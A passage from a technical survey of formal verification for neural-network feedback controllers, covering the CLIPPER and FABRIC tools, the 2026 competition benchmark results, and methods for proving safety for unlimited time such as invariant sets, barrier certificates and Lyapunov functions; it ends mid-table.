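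By default, CLIPPER computes a new box at every time step, which is fast but loses the dependence between steps. If it can't prove the requirement from the boxes, it bounds the state at the critical step directly in terms of the initial state and the disturbances. It then uses the boxes only to set the ranges over which it bounds the individual neurons and plant terms.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time, and adapted the other tools to the same models. CLIPPER returned a result for ten problems, CORA for eight and immrax for seven. For four of the problems, however, sampled runs indicated that the discrete-time model fails the requirement, and a "result" there means only that the tool finished computing an enclosure. Of the other eight, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. The times are in seconds, and a dash means no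 proof:

| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562.0 |
| Simple car | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941.0 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |

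CLIPPER improves most clearly on OvertPoly, an earlier tool that encodes the whole loop as a mixed-integer linear program. CLIPPER uses OvertPoly's grid method for the plant and was 24 to 800 times faster on the three problems that both tools proved. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and on both navigation problems. The reachable set rotates in these problems as the heading changes, and Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's disadvantage to wrapping, since it reports every reachable set as a box.

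The totals overstate CLIPPER's advantage, because the comparison uses the other tools outside the setting they were built for. In the 2026 competition, which uses continuous time, CROWN-Reach proved the cruise control, cart, car and navigation requirements in at most 135 seconds each, but it proved none of them in the discrete-time comparison. CORA likewise proved the attitude control requirement in 5 seconds in the competition.

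The cart result also needs checking. With the paper's one-second time step, the cart's position after three steps is 2 x2(1) + 0.1 sin x3(1). For every state in the initial set, x2(1) is below −1.2, so the position is below −2.3 whatever the network's output, which violates the requirement that it stay between −2 and 2. Either the experiment used a different model or requirement from the printed one, or the reported proofs are wrong.

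In all 12 problems, CLIPPER split only states and never a neuron, so the tests don't show how well it splits neurons. These networks are small, and most of the error came from the plant. Of the 500 neurons in the car's controller, only seven were undecided in the first pass. With 96 parts in each case, splitting in the middle of the horizon made the final enclosures for the car and attitude problems 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, but the analysis took 15 to 25% longer.

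### FABRIC: working from both ends

Forward enclosures tend to be loosest at the end of the horizon, so it can help to analyze the last steps backward from the unsafe states. In the scalar loop, a state below −1 at the end of a period must have been below −2 at the start, because the loop halves x. The interval enclosure after two periods is [−0.75, 1.5], which contains no state below −2, so the third period also ends safely. This removes the false alarm without tightening the forward analysis.

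Bak and Tran also worked backwards when they searched for ACAS Xu collisions. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis for nonlinear plants in discrete time. FABRIC runs F steps forward from the initial set and B steps backward from the unsafe set. The loop is safe if the forward enclosures avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also avoids every backward enclosure.

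The backward steps are difficult because the tool has to bound the network before the relevant states have been identified. FABRIC starts with the whole operating domain and narrows it down. If the domain of the scalar loop is [−4, 4], the control input can be anything from −4 to 4, so a state that ends below −1 may start as high as 1. Over [−4, 1] the input is at least −1, which lowers this upper limit on the starting state to −0.5. The next round lowers it to −1.25, which rules out the false alarm, and further rounds approach the exact value of −2. FABRIC computes these limits with mixed-integer linear programs, which preserve more of the dependence between x and u than separate ranges do.

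If the loop must also reach a goal, the backward set must instead contain only states that are certain to reach it, so the tool has to compute an inner approximation. One of FABRIC's methods samples states, keeps those whose next states all lie in the target, and fits the largest possible box inside the region they span. The tool accepts the box only if a forward analysis confirms that every state in it moves into the target. The loop is certain to reach the goal if the last forward enclosure fits inside the resulting backward set.

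The evaluation used three of the competition's plants, each with newly trained controllers of three sizes. These are the times in seconds, from the fastest to the slowest of the three controllers:

| Plant | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 2.0–3.3 | 6.4–8.9 | 10.1–16.7 |
| Simple car | 1,158–2,928 | 260–409 | 261–385 |
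| Attitude control | 5,823–7,223 | 3,459–4,182 | 7,350–10,659 |

For the car, FABRIC made the safety proof 4 to 7 times faster by replacing the last three of 50 forward steps with backward analysis. But one forward run checks both requirements, while FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. If both matter, FABRIC is only 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for the car, and it takes up to twice as long as forward analysis alone for attitude control. For the cart, it is slower in every case.

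The backward analysis improved more than these totals suggest. Compared with HyBReach-MILP, the best earlier tool, Akinwande and colleagues obtained backward enclosures more than 40 times smaller for the car and over 2,900 times smaller for attitude control, in less time. They chose the numbers of forward and backward steps by hand, always making at least three quarters of the steps forward, and left automating this choice to future work.

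### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The controller can also be trained so that enclosures grow more slowly. The competition's navigation benchmark tests this with two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 in both coordinates, and must be in a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds. One network was trained on individual states with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other was trained on sets of states, with each weight update taking the whole set into account.

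Sasaki and colleagues report these times in seconds:

| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 |
| immrax | no proof | 32.6 |

CORA verified the controller trained on sets about 180 times faster than the standard one, which it could verify only by splitting the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. The immrax result is for a slightly different loop, with continuous feedback. Both controllers meet the requirement, so the training made the proof easier but did not make an unsafe loop safe.

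The scalar loop suggests why this works. With u = −0.2x instead of u = −x, the interval enclosure grows by only 10% per period instead of 50%, but the true set now shrinks by only 10% per period, so the loop takes much longer to settle. A network trained to respond gently may likewise be easier to verify but slower to correct errors. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how well the two navigation controllers drive, so the benchmark does not show whether the faster proof came with worse driving.

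## Which safety properties have been proved on benchmark plants

The annual competition gives the broadest picture of what reachability tools can prove about closed loops. Sasaki and colleagues published the 2026 results in July. Four tools took part: CORA from the Technical University of Munich, CROWN-Reach from the University of Illinois, immrax from Georgia Tech, and JuliaReach from developers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark. Each team chose its own settings for every benchmark and submitted its tool as a self-contained package. All four tools ran on the same 64-core server.

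Sasaki and colleagues, who include developers of all four tools, wanted to survey the field, not rank it. The teams agreed on the benchmarks by compromise, so the selection may suit some tools better than others. Run times also depend on the programming language and the hardware, so small differences mean little. For example, CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use a graphics processor, but the server's published specifications don't list one.

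A verification tool can return three verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool proved the requirement for every initial state, "falsified" means that it found a run that violates the requirement, and "unknown" means that it did neither. Xie and Alanwar point out that an "unknown" verdict carries no information about the system. For example, CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" double pendulum, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this controller meets its requirement.

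The 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems, since some plants come with several controllers or initial conditions. At least one tool proved the requirement in 14 problems and refuted it in seven: five versions of VerticalCAS, the airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum. Two problems remain open. The table leaves out VerticalCAS and the refuted problems. In its formulas, □[a,b] means "always between times a and b" and ◇[a,b] means "at some time between a and b". The third column gives the number of times the controller reads the state before the horizon.

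| Plant | Requirement | Readings | Tools with a proof for the whole initial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | □[0,5] (gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed) | 50 | all four |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | □[0,20] (all variables in [−2, 2]) | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | □[0,1] (all variables in [−1.7, 2]) | 20 | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control | □[0,3] (not in the unsafe box) | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
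| Cart on a spring, two other controllers | ◇[0,5] (in the target) | 10 | all four |
| Simple car | ◇[0,10] (in the target) | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | □[0,6] (not in the obstacle), and in the goal at t = 6 | 30 | all four |
| Navigation, standard controller | the same | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Single pendulum | □[0.5,1] (angle in [0, 1]) | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
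| Quadrotor | altitude settles in [0.94, 1.06] within 5 s | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| CartPole | □[8,10] (position, angle and angular velocity in [−0.001, 0.001]) | 500 | none |
| Spacecraft docking | □[0,40] (speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance) | 40 | none |

Because immrax assumes continuous feedback, its proofs apply to slightly different control loops. Its result for attitude control is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list the requirement as falsified in a table but report a proof in the text.

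### Staying within limits

In the cruise-control benchmark, the network controls a car that starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind another car. The car ahead starts at about 32 m/s and begins to brake. For five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that this requirement is met, taking from 0.12 seconds (immrax) to 3.2 seconds (CORA).

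A controller that commanded no acceleration would pass this test, because the gap after five seconds would be about 67 metres and the requirement is about 52. According to the plant's equations, braking shortens the distance the car ahead travels in that time by about 21 metres, but this car also starts at least 1.8 m/s faster than the one behind, which adds at least 9 metres to the gap. Only a controller that speeds up noticeably could fail. A longer horizon would make the test harder, because the car ahead is still braking when the five seconds end.

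The cart on a spring (TORA in the competition) requires more of its network. The cart carries a weight on a rotating arm, and the network sets the arm's torque. The cart's position and velocity and the arm's angle and angular velocity must all stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The arm starts out turning at 0.5 to 0.6 radians per second. Without torque, its angle would pass 2 in less than five seconds, so the network has to apply some. CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and CORA all proved that the network keeps the four values within bounds, and CORA took 9.0 seconds to do so.

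The strength of a requirement to avoid a set of states depends on the set. In the attitude control benchmark, a network turns a rigid body, and for three seconds the state must stay out of a box defined by a range for each of six variables. A tool therefore only has to show that at every moment at least one variable is out of its range. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each did this in 3 to 7 seconds of computing time, but their proofs don't show that the body ends up pointing the right way.

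### Reaching a target in time

To prove that a loop avoids a set, a tool needs enclosures that miss the set at every moment. To prove that the loop reaches a target, it needs only one moment when the whole enclosure lies inside the target. Overlap is not enough, because the actual states may all be in the part of the enclosure outside the target. A run refutes avoidance if it enters the set at any moment, but it refutes reaching only if it stays outside the target for the whole horizon.

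The cart's two other controllers have to bring its position between −0.1 and 0.2 and its velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 at some time in the first five seconds. All four tools proved this for both controllers, with run times of 0.04 to 7.1 seconds. The cart passes through this target at a speed of at least 0.6, so it stays there for at most half a second. The spring alone brings the cart close to the target. If the arm exerted no force, a cart starting from the middle of the initial set would have a position of 0.21 and a velocity of −0.85 after five seconds, and a small push from the arm is enough to bring it inside.

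The simple car, which Sasaki and colleagues call the unicycle, starts about 10.5 units from the origin. Within 10 seconds it must reach a small box around the origin that also limits its heading and speed. In simulations the car reaches the box only at the last moment. JuliaReach therefore divided the initial set into 21 parts and evaluated its Taylor models exactly at t = 10, because an enclosure of the whole last time step also contains earlier states. JuliaReach's proof took 7 seconds, CORA's took 8, and CROWN-Reach's took 11.

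The benchmark adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration. JuliaReach's proof also assumes that this disturbance is constant, so it does not cover every case if the disturbance can change over time. The effect is small, because such a disturbance could move the car by at most 0.005 units in ten seconds if the controller did not react to it. But a car that arrives at the last moment may have little margin.

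A reach requirement normally lets trajectories reach the goal at different times. Akinwande and colleagues define it this way for CLIPPER, where the trajectory from each initial state must be in the goal at some time. Their reachability analysis checks the stronger condition that the whole enclosure is in the goal at a single time. This condition is sufficient for the requirement but not necessary.

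Splitting the initial set can help even when the enclosures are exact. Suppose x moves to the right at speed 1, starting anywhere between 0 and 2, and the goal is the range from 5 to 6. Every trajectory reaches the goal within five seconds, but the one that starts at 2 is in it only from t = 3 to t = 4, and the one that starts at 0 enters at t = 5. The two are never in the goal at the same time, so the stronger condition fails. Splitting the initial set at 1 solves the problem, because all trajectories that start between 1 and 2 are in the goal at t = 4, and all those that start between 0 and 1 are in it at t = 5.

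The navigation benchmark requires a robot to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The obstacle lies on the straight line from the robot's start to the goal, so the robot has to go around it. The robot must be in the goal at exactly t = 6, so the benchmark itself requires all trajectories to be in the goal at one common time. The goal limits only the robot's position, so the robot may still be moving when it gets there and may leave again.

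### Settling into a band

Control engineers often describe a transient by its overshoot, which is how far the state goes past its target value, and its settling time, which is how long it takes to enter a band around that value and stay there. Both can be written as limits over a bounded time. If the target value is r > 0, an overshoot of at most 10% is

□[0,T] (x ≤ 1.1 r),

and settling to within 2% by time S is

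□[S,T] (0.98 r ≤ x ≤ 1.02 r).

The single pendulum has a requirement of the second kind. It starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. The three tools that model the control period proved that it does.

CartPole's requirement is much stricter. The pole's angle and the cart's position can each start up to 0.1 away from zero, and between 8 and 10 seconds both of them and the pole's angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero. The enclosure therefore has to shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in angle and position, over hundreds of readings that can each add error.

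CORA proved the requirement in 227 seconds, but only after cutting the range of each of the four initial variables to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's verdict was unknown. Covering the original set would take 81 boxes of the smaller size, and CORA would need about five hours to check them all at the same speed. But the proof covers only the middle box, and boxes nearer the edge may be harder to prove.

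For the quadrotor, Sasaki and colleagues require the altitude to reach the band from 0.94 to 1.06 and remain there, with a horizon of five seconds. They do not give a settling time, so the requirement, read literally, is met by any quadrotor that is in the band at t = 5, even if it entered at that instant. To require settling, the property would need a deadline earlier than t = 5 for entering the band.

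Tools also differed widely on the quadrotor, whose three position coordinates and three velocity components each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the requirement for this whole set in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after each range was cut to one hundredth, from −0.004 to 0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original six-dimensional volume. Covering the original set with boxes of this size would take more than 300,000 years at about ten seconds per box. JuliaReach might succeed with somewhat larger boxes, but splitting the set clearly can't make up for this much lost precision.

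### A speed limit that depends on distance

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another, and the permitted speed falls as the distance shrinks. For 40 seconds,

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance,

where n = 0.001027 is the rate at which the spacecraft orbit, in radians per second. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the safe set is curved. All the other benchmarks use limits that are linear in the state.

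Two results from Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear requirement isn't the main reason no tool has settled this problem, although they blame it and it may contribute. CORA's enclosure grows so much over the 40 seconds that it would probably fail to prove a linear limit too. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear requirement in 7 seconds once the range of each initial velocity component was halved.

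Some initial states are already close to the speed limit. Each of the two position coordinates starts between 70 and 106, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest corner, the distance is 99 and the permitted speed is 0.403. The highest initial speed is 0.28 × √2 = 0.396, less than 2% below the limit. If the spacecraft flew straight toward the other spacecraft from that corner without using its thrusters, it would exceed the limit after about 11 seconds. A tool therefore has to bound the effect of the network's braking precisely. With the velocity ranges halved, the highest initial speed is 0.198, about half the limit, so a much looser bound is enough.

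A single simulation from that corner would be a useful test. The random runs look safe, but they rarely start so close to the limit, so they are weak evidence here.

### What bounded-time proofs leave out

"The loop never enters B" is a condition for unlimited time, so a proof that covers only the time up to T does not establish it, however large T is. For example, a state that starts at 0.1 and follows dx/dt = 0.01x stays below 1 for 230 seconds. A tool can therefore prove □[0,200] (x ≤ 1), even though x goes on to grow without limit.

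Convergence also needs more than a bounded-time proof. A loop converges to a resting point if, for every band around that point, however narrow, the state eventually stays inside the band forever. The CartPole requirement covers one band for two seconds. Even a proof for the full initial set would not rule out the pole swinging by 0.0005 radians forever, or falling over at t = 11.

The proofs are also limited in scale. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Apart from the VerticalCAS networks, which have nine outputs each, none has more than 12 inputs or six outputs. Open-loop verifiers can handle much larger networks for some properties. Every proof that covers a whole initial set spans at most 50 readings. CartPole is the only benchmark with a longer sequence, and CORA had to shrink the initial set for it.

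Some tests outside the competition use larger controllers, though in discrete time. To test FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers with half, the same and twice the number of neurons in the competition's versions. The competition's network for the simple car has 500 neurons, so their largest controller for it had 1,000.

### Changes since 2025

The 2025 round used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). All four tools returned the same verdicts in both years. JuliaReach became faster on several problems after its developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries. Its proof for the cart's ReLU controller now takes 66 seconds instead of 232, and its proof for the double pendulum takes 14 minutes instead of 40. It became slightly slower on attitude control and navigation.

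NNV, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2020, also took part in 2025. It settled 15 problems, all of which at least one other tool also settled. The benchmarks were already in use in 2024, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the 2025 round added only one verified problem, which CORA solved.

Together, the tools have settled 21 of the 23 problems, so methods can keep improving while adding few new verdicts. Sasaki and colleagues recommend harder benchmarks with larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more demanding requirements. They also want a standard file format for the requirements, which participants currently receive as plain text. With a formal format, whoever writes the quadrotor's requirement would have to include a settling time or specify that there is none.

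In September 2026, two months after the competition results, Akinwande and colleagues published tests of CLIPPER and five other tools on discrete-time versions of the benchmarks. None of the six proved the quadrotor or docking requirement. They also classed both of the cart's reach requirements as failing in discrete time, although all four competition tools had proved them in continuous time.

The time step explains this contradiction. The discrete models use Euler's method with a step of 0.5 seconds, which enlarges the cart's swing by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, at each step. Over ten steps, this alone triples the swing. The arm's force can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.05 per step, too little to compensate. Before the second step, the cart is too far left to be in the target. From the second step on, its position and velocity together are farther from zero than any point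 in the target. No network could meet the requirement in this model, so the failure comes from the discretization and is not evidence against the controllers.

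## Proofs for unlimited time

A bounded-time proof covers a trajectory only up to its horizon T. In the two-variable loop, whose limit is x1 ≤ 2, the trajectory from x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 crosses the limit at about t = 0.32, so a proof up to T = 0.3 would be correct but would not cover the violation. A proof for unlimited time needs an argument that can be applied repeatedly.

### Closing the tube

The one-period analysis can prove safety for unlimited time. Suppose every trajectory that is in a set S at one reading stays safe until the next reading and is back in S at that reading. Then a trajectory that is in S at the first reading is in S at every later one, so the same proof covers every period.

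In the scalar loop, dx/dt = u with u = −x and a period of 0.5, S can be [−2, 2]. If the controller reads x0 at the start of a period, the state follows x(t) = x0 (1 − t), so it moves towards zero and has halved when the period ends. Every trajectory that starts a period in [−2, 2] therefore stays in that interval and ends the period in [−1, 1]. If every unsafe state lies outside [−2, 2], the loop is safe forever from any starting state in S.

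The enclosure has to be tight enough to show this. A tool that stores separate ranges for x and u must allow any u between −2 and 2 for every x, so it computes [−3, 3] at the end of the period. The proof fails because that range is not inside [−2, 2]. The state also has to include everything that affects the next period, such as the previous advisory in ACAS Xu or the memory of a recurrent controller.

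The trajectories may leave S and take longer than one period to return. In the two-variable loop, which has continuous feedback, let x1 start between −1 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4. From the corner (1, 0.4), x1 first climbs to 1.56. By t = 1.4 all trajectories are back in the box, and none has come near 2, so the loop stays safe forever if it starts in this box.

Some initial sets can't serve as S. For example, if x1 starts at 0 and x2 between 0 and 0.6, most trajectories never return to x1 = 0. A bounded-time tube can still show that all trajectories from such a set enter a different set that is invariant. At t = 0.69, x1 is at most 1.5 and x2 at most 0.15, so every trajectory is inside the box |x1| ≤ 2 and |x2| ≤ 0.2. No trajectory leaves that box, and the tube stays within the limit up to t = 0.69, so the two proofs together cover all time. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023),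 in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give the general rule that a safety property extends to infinite time if the system is certain to enter an invariant set. The invariant set must also contain no unsafe states.

They add that tools for bounded-time safety, such as JuliaReach, do not readily extend to this task. A tight reachable tube can confirm that a proposed set is invariant, but it doesn't provide a candidate set to check.

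### Checking only the boundary

A trajectory cannot leave a set without crossing its boundary, so with continuous feedback it is enough to check which way the state moves there. Nagumo's condition requires the velocity everywhere on the boundary to point into the set or along its edge. On the side x1 = 2 of the box above, dx1/dt = −2 + 10 x2, which is never positive because x2 is at most 0.2. On the side x2 = 0.2, dx2/dt = −0.4, which is negative. By symmetry, the condition also holds on the opposite sides. This proves that the box is invariant without computing a flowpipe.

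*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) applies this condition to linear plants with a neural controller. For flat-sided sets, it reduces the check to a small subset of the boundary points.

Harapanahalli and colleagues handle nonlinear plants with disturbances. For a box with n state variables, they bound the velocity separately on each of the 2n sides by substituting a network verifier's linear bounds on the controller's output into the plant's equations. The substitution preserves the stabilising effect of the feedback, which would be lost if the state and input had separate ranges.

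They then let each side of the box move at its computed bound. If the first box passes the test, it shrinks, and every smaller box along the way is invariant too. In the two-variable loop, the box with half-widths 2 and 0.2 shrinks to about 1.2 and 0.03 after one time unit. The trajectories stay inside the shrinking box, so the calculation also shows where they are heading. When upright boxes fit the dynamics poorly, a change of coordinates turns them into slanted ones. Harapanahalli and colleagues demonstrated the method on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

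A proof of this kind assumes that the controller updates continuously, and it can fail if the control input is held constant for too long between readings. If the scalar loop reads its state only every 2.5 time units, each reading is −1.5 times the previous one, so the state oscillates with growing amplitude. With continuous feedback, it would converge to zero without oscillating. A sampled loop therefore still needs the one-period tube.

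### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Boxes are a poor match for many invariant sets. A barrier certificate describes a set with a curved boundary by means of a function h. It is at least zero at every initial state and negative at every unsafe state, and no trajectory crosses from one side to the other. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along trajectories. Let g(x) be the state one reading after x, and let α and κ be positive constants, at most 1 in the sampled case:

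| Function | Condition for a sampled loop | Condition for continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate h | h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0 | dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0 |
| Lyapunov function V | V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) | dV/dt ≤ −κV |

The chain rule gives dh/dt and dV/dt from the plant's equations, so there is no need to solve them. The sampled conditions cover only the states at the readings, so a one-period tube must cover the time between readings.

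The barrier condition allows h to fall, but only slowly near zero. If h starts positive, it can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. For the two-variable loop, one such function is

h = 80 x2 − (x1 + 10 x2)².

The sum x1 + 10 x2 decays like e^(−t) and x2 like e^(−2t), so dh/dt = −2h, and the condition holds with α = 2. Since (a + b)² ≥ 4ab, 80 x2 is at least 40 x1 x2 wherever h ≥ 0, so x1 cannot exceed 2. If x1 starts at 0, this certificate covers every starting x2 from 0 to 0.8, while the invariant box reaches only 0.2. No certificate could cover more, because starting values above 0.8 break the limit.

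A barrier certificate proves safety but not convergence. A loop whose state never moves satisfies the condition for any h.

A Lyapunov function proves convergence. For the two-variable loop, V = x1² + 16 x2² is a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.3, so every trajectory tends to zero. V can also prove safety, because no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ ρ if V decreases throughout it. All states with V < 4 have x1 below 2, so if x1 starts at 0 and x2 starts below 0.5, V proves that x1 stays below 2. If x1 starts at 0 and x2 at 1, V starts at 16, and the set V ≤ 16 includes states with x1 = 4. V still proves that this trajectory converges, but it does not prove that x1 stays below 2, and x1 does exceed 2 on this trajectory.

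A bounded disturbance weakens both conclusions slightly. Suppose V(g(x)) is at most (1 − κ) V(x) + v. Once V is at most v/κ, it stays at or below that value, so the loop settles near the resting point instead of at it. Li and colleagues give a condition of this kind that a verifier can check over all permitted states and disturbances.

When disturbances are random, a certificate can instead bound the probability of becoming unsafe. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses a nonnegative function whose expected value does not increase from one step to the next outside the unsafe set. If this function is at least 1 at every unsafe state and equals 0.01 at the initial state, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1%. The paper also derives an upper bound on the probability of staying safe forever, using a different condition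 that requires the expected value to grow.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

Finding h or V by hand is rarely possible when the controller is a trained network. VerSAILLE takes its invariant set from existing control theory. The alternative is to train a second network to be the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues explain that this network may not be valid, because the functions it can represent may not include a certificate and because training penalises violations at only finitely many states. A verifier therefore has to check the trained network.

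*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a V that makes part of the check unnecessary. This V is the size of the difference between a network's outputs at x and at the resting point, plus a term that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. V therefore has the right sign for any weights, and only its decrease needs proof.

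The decrease needs to hold only inside the set V < ρ, but the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to convert the problem. The user picks a box around the resting point and asks the verifier to prove, for every x in the box, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

States outside the set satisfy the first half of the statement, so the verifier doesn't need to prove anything about how they move. If the statement holds, the part of the box where V < ρ is invariant, and every trajectory that starts there converges.

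Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then used the largest set V < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues show how much of the invariant region this can miss, using an example with two state variables, the rule g(x) = 0.9x and V equal to the squared distance from zero. If the box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, the whole square is invariant, but the earlier methods certify only the circle inside it, which is 79% of the area. With six variables, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box.

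For continuous feedback, the verifier also needs the slope of V, so the software adds the steps of the chain rule to the graph it analyses. The state must also not escape through the sides of the box, which requires a check like Nagumo's wherever the set touches them. At the resting point, V and its rate of change are both zero, so even a small error in the bounds makes the proof fail. Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small set around that point. The verifier then proves that every trajectory enters this small set and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the resting point.

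One of the tutorial's discrete-time examples instead uses a tolerance that lets V(g(x)) exceed 0.9 V(x) by up to 0.000001. By the argument for disturbances, a proof with this tolerance allows V to remain anywhere below 0.00001. That makes little practical difference, but the user should choose the tolerance relative to the scale of V.

The worked examples in the tutorial are small. The Lyapunov examples, one of which is a Van der Pol oscillator, have two state variables, and the reachability example has one state variable and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Li and colleagues give no run times for them, only a default limit of 360 seconds for computing bounds. The examples show how to pose a problem to the verifier, but they are weak evidence about how large a problem it can solve.

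The tutorial compares speed only for training methods. In counterexample-guided training, a search finds states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. This often needs a carefully chosen starting network, and the trained network may still be hard to verify. Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. It divides the state space into boxes, penalises each box in which the bound fails to prove the condition, and splits the boxes that remain unproved. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the model from certified training was five times faster to verify.

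Yang and colleagues use the kind of search that needs less computation during training and run the full verifier only afterwards. Their controllers also work when a sensor measures only part of the state. A second network estimates the rest, and the proof has to treat the estimation error as additional state. For a pendulum whose angle is the only measurement, this raises the number of variables from two to four. The pendulum's motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Yang and colleagues proved convergence in discrete time for this pendulum and for a planar quadrotor, and report that they were the first to do so for neural controllers that measure only part of the state.

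### Dividing the proof between two tools

A set of states proves safety for all time, by induction on the steps, if it contains all initial states and no unsafe ones, and no step leads out of it. Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) deals with the last condition, which is usually the hardest. A general-purpose logic solver can handle the plant but struggles with a large network, and many network verifiers cannot express the plant.

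Zhou and Tripakis therefore check the condition in two steps. The network verifier bounds the controller's outputs over a box of states. The logic solver then checks whether every state in the box, combined with every output within those bounds, leads back into the candidate invariant. If some combinations do and others don't, the algorithm splits the box and repeats both steps. If every combination leads outside the candidate, it is not an invariant and the algorithm stops.

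The intermediate result must record which outputs belong to which states. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and start again. The network outputs −1 to count up and 1 to reset. A solver given only the fact that the output is −1 or 1 cannot rule out the counter going from 3 to 4. The proof succeeds if the solver is also given the fact that the output at 3 is always 1.

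Their experiments use a point that moves through a two-dimensional region by 0.1 times the network's output at each step. The point has to keep its first coordinate between 0.22 and 0.98 and its second between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle. In a second version of the problem, each move may cover anything from half to all of the commanded distance. The networks have two layers, and the times are in seconds:

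| Neurons per layer | Exact moves, single check | Exact moves, split check | Uncertain moves, single check | Uncertain moves, split check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 39.7 | 0.8 |
| 48 | 410.1 | 0.5 | 3,002.2 | 0.4 |
| 56 | 1,203.8 | 0.4 | over 3,600 | 0.5 |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.2 | over 3,600 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.9 | over 3,600 | 5.2 |

For 48 neurons and uncertain moves, the split check was about 7,000 times faster. It disproved the invariant for the network with 128 neurons and exact moves, and proved it in every other case. The disproof means that some state in the rectangle leads out of it. The network may still be safe, because the loop may never reach such a state, and it could leave the rectangle without leaving the safe region.

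These are discrete-time models. The proof also covers the time between readings if the point moves in a straight line from one reading to the next, because a line between two points in a rectangle stays inside it, but most plants do not move in straight lines.

The method checks a candidate but does not find one. For two variables and a rectangular safe region, a slightly smaller rectangle is an obvious guess. For a quadrotor, the shape is much harder to guess, and Zhou and Tripakis leave automatic generation of candidates to future work.

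### Training for a longer horizon

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) consider invariance too hard to achieve for all but the simplest dynamics. They instead train controllers whose safety can be proved for a bounded time, and try to make that time long.

The controller is first trained to be safe at the first time step, and then further steps are added one at a time. At each stage, a verifier encloses the states reachable from a grid of initial boxes, and the training penalises enclosures that overlap the unsafe set. A controller that improves at step 40 may get worse at step 10, so the algorithm also keeps training on boxes that came close to the unsafe set earlier. To save memory, it computes the enclosures several steps at a time, starting each segment from the last enclosure of the previous one. If it still cannot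 prove safety for some initial boxes, it trains additional controllers for them, and the initial state determines which controller runs.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best of six other methods | Reward | Best reward of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
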